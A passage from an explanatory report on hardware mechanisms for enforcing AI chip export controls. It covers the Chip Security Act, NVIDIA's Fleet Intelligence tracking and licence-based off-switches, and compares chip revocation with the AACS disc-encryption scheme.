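| Fixed set | It works, but only in a small group | The limits on its connections |
| Guarantee processor | It refuses computations that break the rules | The enclosure or the process for updating the rules |

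### What Congress would require

The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, focuses on locating chips rather than disabling them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version he introduced would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic location checks by a server. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

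The Senate bill has two stages, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In the first, location verification would become compulsory within 180 days. In the second, the Commerce Department would have a year to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is computing, and could then require them within another two years. A licence or a guarantee processor might suit the second stage.

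But a clause in the bill contradicts that reading. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act* as saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group concludes that the bill forbids kill switches, but the quoted words only prevent the Commerce Department from using this law to demand one. A maker could still choose to build one.

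The requirement may also have become weaker. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, November 2026) listed three ways to track chips under the current draft: inspections of data centres, assurances from companies, or signals from the chip itself. If inspections or assurances are enough, makers might not have to change their chips.

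The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. In July, *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the bill was due to join two others in the Senate's annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, gave it on 3 December. The package had not yet been published or passed at that point.

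Of the two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for information about smuggling (sponsors' statements, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

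Export rules have begun to cover the use of chips as well as their sale. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed an American licence to supply more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s if the rule counts points as earlier export rules did. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The rule places a legal obligation on the data centre, so the chips need no new features.

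### NVIDIA's objections and its tracking software

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA replied in August with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a built-in kill switch would be a weakness that hackers could exploit and owners couldn't remove.

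The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has made a similar objection to location verification, saying it would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that use them. The objection seems much stronger against licences than against location checks. A chip answers a location check by signing a random number, which is little more than it already does for attestation. An attacker who took over a licensing system could stop a whole country's data centres, while one who abused a location check would learn roughly where the chip is.

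NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that an American authority can track or switch off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects exports to increase instead, because officials who can check where chips are could approve more sales. Officials could grant more licences even if fewer foreign customers want the chips.

There is now little dispute that tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA had put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

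By then NVIDIA had its own tracking software, which it first described as an optional service that customers install themselves to monitor the health of their GPUs. The software can read data from the chips but can't change their settings, and NVIDIA repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches. In a statement to Wccftech, the company added that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It does this using communication delays and data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

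On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. These customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips to American export auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress.

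The new rule has considerable gaps. NVIDIA gave no start date, and the software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small fraction of the millions the company has sold. NVIDIA says the software runs attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it can't verify older chips such as the H100 this way. It repeats the check daily on the newer chips.

Fleet Intelligence also depends on the people who run the server to keep it installed. A neocloud that wants to keep buying from NVIDIA has a strong reason to do so. The buyer of a smuggled chip can remove the software, and although the missing reports may lead auditors to the company that parted with the chip, the chip will keep working.

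## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Proposals to control AI chips have a lot in common with digital rights management (DRM), the general name for systems like AACS. Rohlf (2024), in a blog post, called them "conceptually very similar" to DRM. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares operating licences for chips to the product licences that unlock software. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, notes that very similar techniques are now used well beyond films, to hinder cheating in games and protect banking apps on phones.

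The disc record allows a closer comparison. It suggests that revoking compromised AI chips works only if five premises hold (the list is a reconstruction from that record, not a published one):

1. Somebody notices the compromise.
2. The authority can trace it to one chip or a small group.
3. The chip needs something new that the authority can withhold.
4. The attacker can't get around this with another chip's key, or with a key that many chips share.
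5. The harm to innocent owners is bearable.

### Noticing the compromise

Film pirates did little to hide that they had broken AACS. The hackers of 2007 published their keys, and SlySoft kept its keys secret but sold AnyDVD openly. A company that trains a model on smuggled chips doesn't need to sell a circumvention tool to customers, and it has strong reasons to keep quiet.

A large cluster is harder to hide than a disc player, though. Ten thousand NVIDIA H100 GPUs, at 700 watts each, need 7 megawatts before cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, notes that electricity use and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. But power use alone doesn't show which chips are inside or distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise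 false alarms.

The authority may therefore have to look for missing chips instead of leaked keys. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that a regulator could stop issuing licences for chips that its inspectors find missing. CNAS likewise says that chip controls need a way to track ownership, and inspections where tampering is a concern.

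Licences also put pressure on undetected smugglers, who must keep submitting false applications. AACS's scheduled renewal of software keys similarly worked without anyone having to discover a leak. But if the authority approves applications automatically, a smuggler can go on applying in the original buyer's name.

### Finding the chip and its holder

AACS LA often couldn't trace a leak to one player. Each AI chip with attestation has its own key, so the authority doesn't need a tracing procedure to identify which chip's key an attacker is using.

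Identifying a chip does not identify who has it. The maker knows the first buyer, but the chip may have changed hands since. Somebody may also have stolen its key and be using it to sign attestation reports for other machines. The authority might notice this if one chip seems to be in two places at once, or to have done more work than one chip can do. To spot these signs, the people who check the reports would have to pool their records, which those who check them locally may not want to do.

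Unique keys don't help investigators who have only the finished model, because the model, like a film decrypted from an unmarked disc, doesn't show which device produced it. Ansari describes "proof-of-learning" protocols, in which a developer saves snapshots of the model during training so that an inspector can later repeat parts of the run. These could help an honest developer support a claim about how it trained a model, but a smuggler would be unlikely to keep such records.

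### What takes the place of the new disc

AACS LA could revoke players because their owners wanted to watch new films. A working chip needs only electricity and cooling to keep computing, so an authority that wants to revoke chips has to make them need something new. This could be licences, firmware, encrypted models or access to services.

Licences are the most promising idea to carry over to AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses the term "deadman's switch" for a design in which a chip stops working without a licence. The authority can't rely on sending an "off" signal instead, because it may not know where the chips are, and their owner can shield them and disconnect them from the internet.

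Withholding a licence from a chip restricts its owner more than withholding a new disc's media key from a player. A revoked player still plays every older disc, whereas a chip without a licence runs slowly or not at all, whatever its owner wants to compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that this would discourage smuggling, because a smuggled chip would be useless without approval.

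A revoked chip can run only on the licences it has already received. The example licence in Petrie's firmware design allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. A week is about 0.4 percent of a five-year working life, so the delay matters little to the regulator. By contrast, the 98-day AACS delay in 2007 left new films unprotected during their best weeks of sales. To prevent owners from stockpiling licences, Petrie suggests that the regulator require proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

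A chip records the licences it has used in secure memory, which fills quickly if the licences are short. Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses one bit and a chip has 100 spare bits, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. A chip without such memory can generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the authority to sign that number.

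New firmware is a weaker means of control, because an owner whose chips work can keep the old version. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks any chip without up-to-date firmware. That would give owners a reason to update, but the module would then do the same job as a licence check.

Encrypted models are the closest equivalent to new discs. A developer could encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that only approved chips could run it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved research question. A revoked chip would still run the models it already had, but not new encrypted ones. Its owner could also train a model from scratch or use one with openly published weights, which nobody can recall, as Ansari notes.

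This approach would also bring back the problem that AACS never solved. If the developer encrypts the same weights for a whole fleet, an attacker who compromises just one chip can decrypt them and put them online. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte, as much as 40 Blu-ray discs, but that would hardly hinder anyone with the hardware to run it. The developer could trace the leak by giving each customer slightly different weights, as AACS did with scenes in films, but only after the model was out.

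Services that require attestation can refuse a revoked chip immediately but, as with NVIDIA's certificates, this doesn't stop its owner from training a model privately.

### A film needs copying only once

The most important difference between films and chips is that anyone can copy a decrypted film, but nobody can copy computing power. A smuggler who unlocks one of 10,000 locked chips still has to unlock the other 9,999. The failures of AACS therefore don't show that locking chips would fail too.

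The difference matters much less if the same cheap attack works on every chip. Rohlf distinguishes between a software flaw that lets an attacker bypass the lock on all chips and a design that forces the attacker to extract a unique key from each one using custom hardware. The WinDVD attack was like the first case, because the same method worked on every copy.

Petrie's embedded off-switch is designed to make attackers work on each chip separately. Thousands of small circuits (security blocks) would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block generates a random number and allows its operation only after receiving a licence signed for that number. It loses whatever remains of the licence's allowance when the power goes off, so it needs no permanent memory. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without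 damaging the operations they control. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

The blocks store only the authority's public key, which can check licences but not create them. An attacker who extracts this key therefore gains nothing, unlike one who extracts a player's device keys.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against side channels and glitching, which means disturbing a circuit, for instance through its power supply, so that it skips a check. The side-channel concern seems misplaced for Petrie's main design, because its blocks have no secret key to reveal. It does apply to some of the backup blocks Petrie proposes, because those store secret keys. Glitching could work on any of the blocks, but the attacker would have to glitch thousands of them in each chip.

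Ansari agrees that physical attacks don't scale well. Even a state with a specialist laboratory would find it uneconomical to edit the circuits of thousands of chips one by one, and Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat. But an attack can be fairly expensive and still be worthwhile. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it spent the whole budget on unlocking 10,000 chips, it could afford $100,000 per chip.

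*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It predicts that controls built into AI chips will probably have flaws that take a major effort to repair, up to replacing millions of chips, so it proposes using separate hardware for verification. The history of disc encryption supports this concern, since the 4C Entity couldn't replace the weak C2 cipher in players it had already licensed.

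A stolen signing key would cause a similar problem for Petrie's blocks. The public key is wired permanently into each chip, so every chip with that key would keep accepting licences signed by the thief. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

An attacker may not need to break the lock. Rohlf points out that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has one, adversaries will get the computing power they need in the easiest way available. For years, that could mean using the millions of chips sold without a lock.

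### Harm to innocent owners

When each chip has a unique key, the authority can stop one chip without affecting any other, which AACS LA couldn't do with copies of WinDVD. If it stops the wrong chip, it can issue a new licence.

This no longer helps when a whole generation of chips has the same flaw. The authority would then face the same choice as with a flaw in a popular disc player: it could revoke one chip after another, or revoke the whole generation and shut down data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong. It would have even more reason to hesitate than AACS LA, because the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

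Licensing also makes every owner depend on the authority's systems. Petrie suggests preparing for network failures by making licences valid for several days and, in an emergency, delivering them by satellite or on storage devices.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. AACS did not carry this risk, because existing players would still have played existing discs if AACS LA had lost all its keys.

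### Is broadcast encryption needed?

The formulas for discs also apply to chips. The sizes below are a new calculation, since there seems to be no published comparison for AI chips. Suppose the authority has revoked 10,000 of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) chips.

With subset difference, each chip stores 24²/2 + 24/2 + 1 = 301 labels, or 4.8 kilobytes, according to Naor and colleagues' formula. AACS LA counts 1.28 groups per revocation and 21 bytes per group, so the header for 10,000 revocations takes 10,000 × 1.28 × 21 = 268,800 bytes. A plain revocation list with AACS's 8-byte entries takes 80,000 bytes.

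An individual licence could be very short. If the chip's number, the licence number and the allowance take 8 bytes each and the signature takes 64, the total is 88 bytes, however many chips the authority has revoked.

| | Subset difference | Revocation list | Individual licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size with 10,000 revoked chips | 268,800 bytes, the same for everyone | 80,000 bytes plus signatures, the same for everyone | 88 bytes per chip |
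| Secrets in the chip | 301 labels | One key to prove its identity | None needed to check a licence |
| What stops a revoked chip | It can't decrypt new material | Somebody else refuses to deal with it | It runs out of allowance |
| What the method depends on | New encrypted material that the owner wants | A checker with an up-to-date list | A trusted clock, secure memory or a signed reply to each request |

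All these sizes are trivial for a data centre. An operator with 10,000 chips would receive 880 kilobytes of licences, which is more than the subset difference header but less than many photographs. The choice of method therefore depends on what the chips can do and what the authority wants to prevent.

The tree is best for sending the same encrypted material to offline chips that have no trusted clock or memory. For example, a courier might take a new model to an isolated data centre on a storage device. With a tree, a revoked chip can't decrypt the new model. If the chips relied on a revocation list instead, the owner could give them an old one. A licence wouldn't work either, because the chips couldn't record that they had used it or request a new one.

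But a tree can't make such chips stop computing. If the authority used it to send out a new operating key every month, a chip without a clock or memory couldn't distinguish an old header from the latest one, so its owner could keep using a header from before the revocation. To enforce a time limit, the chip needs a clock, secure memory or two-way contact with the authority. A chip with any of these can use individual licences, which are simpler.

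Subset difference also requires secrets in every chip and keys that many chips share, which would expose it to attacks such as pirate evolution. Most proposals for AI chips therefore don't need broadcast encryption. It would be useful mainly for distributing encrypted models, where one compromised chip could leak the model to everyone.

Petrie's security blocks make individual licensing more demanding, because each block needs its own licence. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second, compared with 23 a minute for a million chips that each need one licence a month.

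### Objections to a power to disable chips

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. Whoever controls it has power over every country that imports the chips, and many governments will find that unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their nuclear plants. Ansari also warns that oppressive governments could misuse remote disabling, and that large AI companies could use it to keep out competitors.

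AACS LA had much less power than an authority that licenses chips would have. Its licence listed the permitted grounds for revocation, manufacturers could usually go to arbitration, and a revoked player could still play older discs. An authority that withholds a chip's licence can stop all of the chip's work, which makes licences more effective than revocation through new discs but also makes their abuse more harmful.

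Sharing the power to disable chips among several governments solves only part of the problem. If all of them must sign each licence, any one can stop the chips by refusing. If two thirds are enough, that majority can cut off the others. Ansari found proposals for sharing this power, but no detailed design.

NVIDIA's objection that hackers could exploit a kill switch applies to licensing too. A hostile state could stop another country's data centres without taking over the licensing system, by deleting the signing key or cutting the connection to the authority until licences expired. Licensing would create this risk, although the backups and longer licences that Petrie recommends would reduce it.

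Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. Player manufacturers had to accept AACS's terms because their products couldn't play the studios' discs without its keys. But a chip computes just as well without an off-switch, so a supplier outside the system can advertise the lack of one as an advantage.

CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching export controls risked the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains and argued that controls built into the chips would allow narrower restrictions. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development.

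This also limits the time available. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop sufficiently secure hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years before enough of it is in use. If the work started at the end of 2026, lockable chips would become widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034. They would give the authority much leverage only if buyers still had no good alternative by then.
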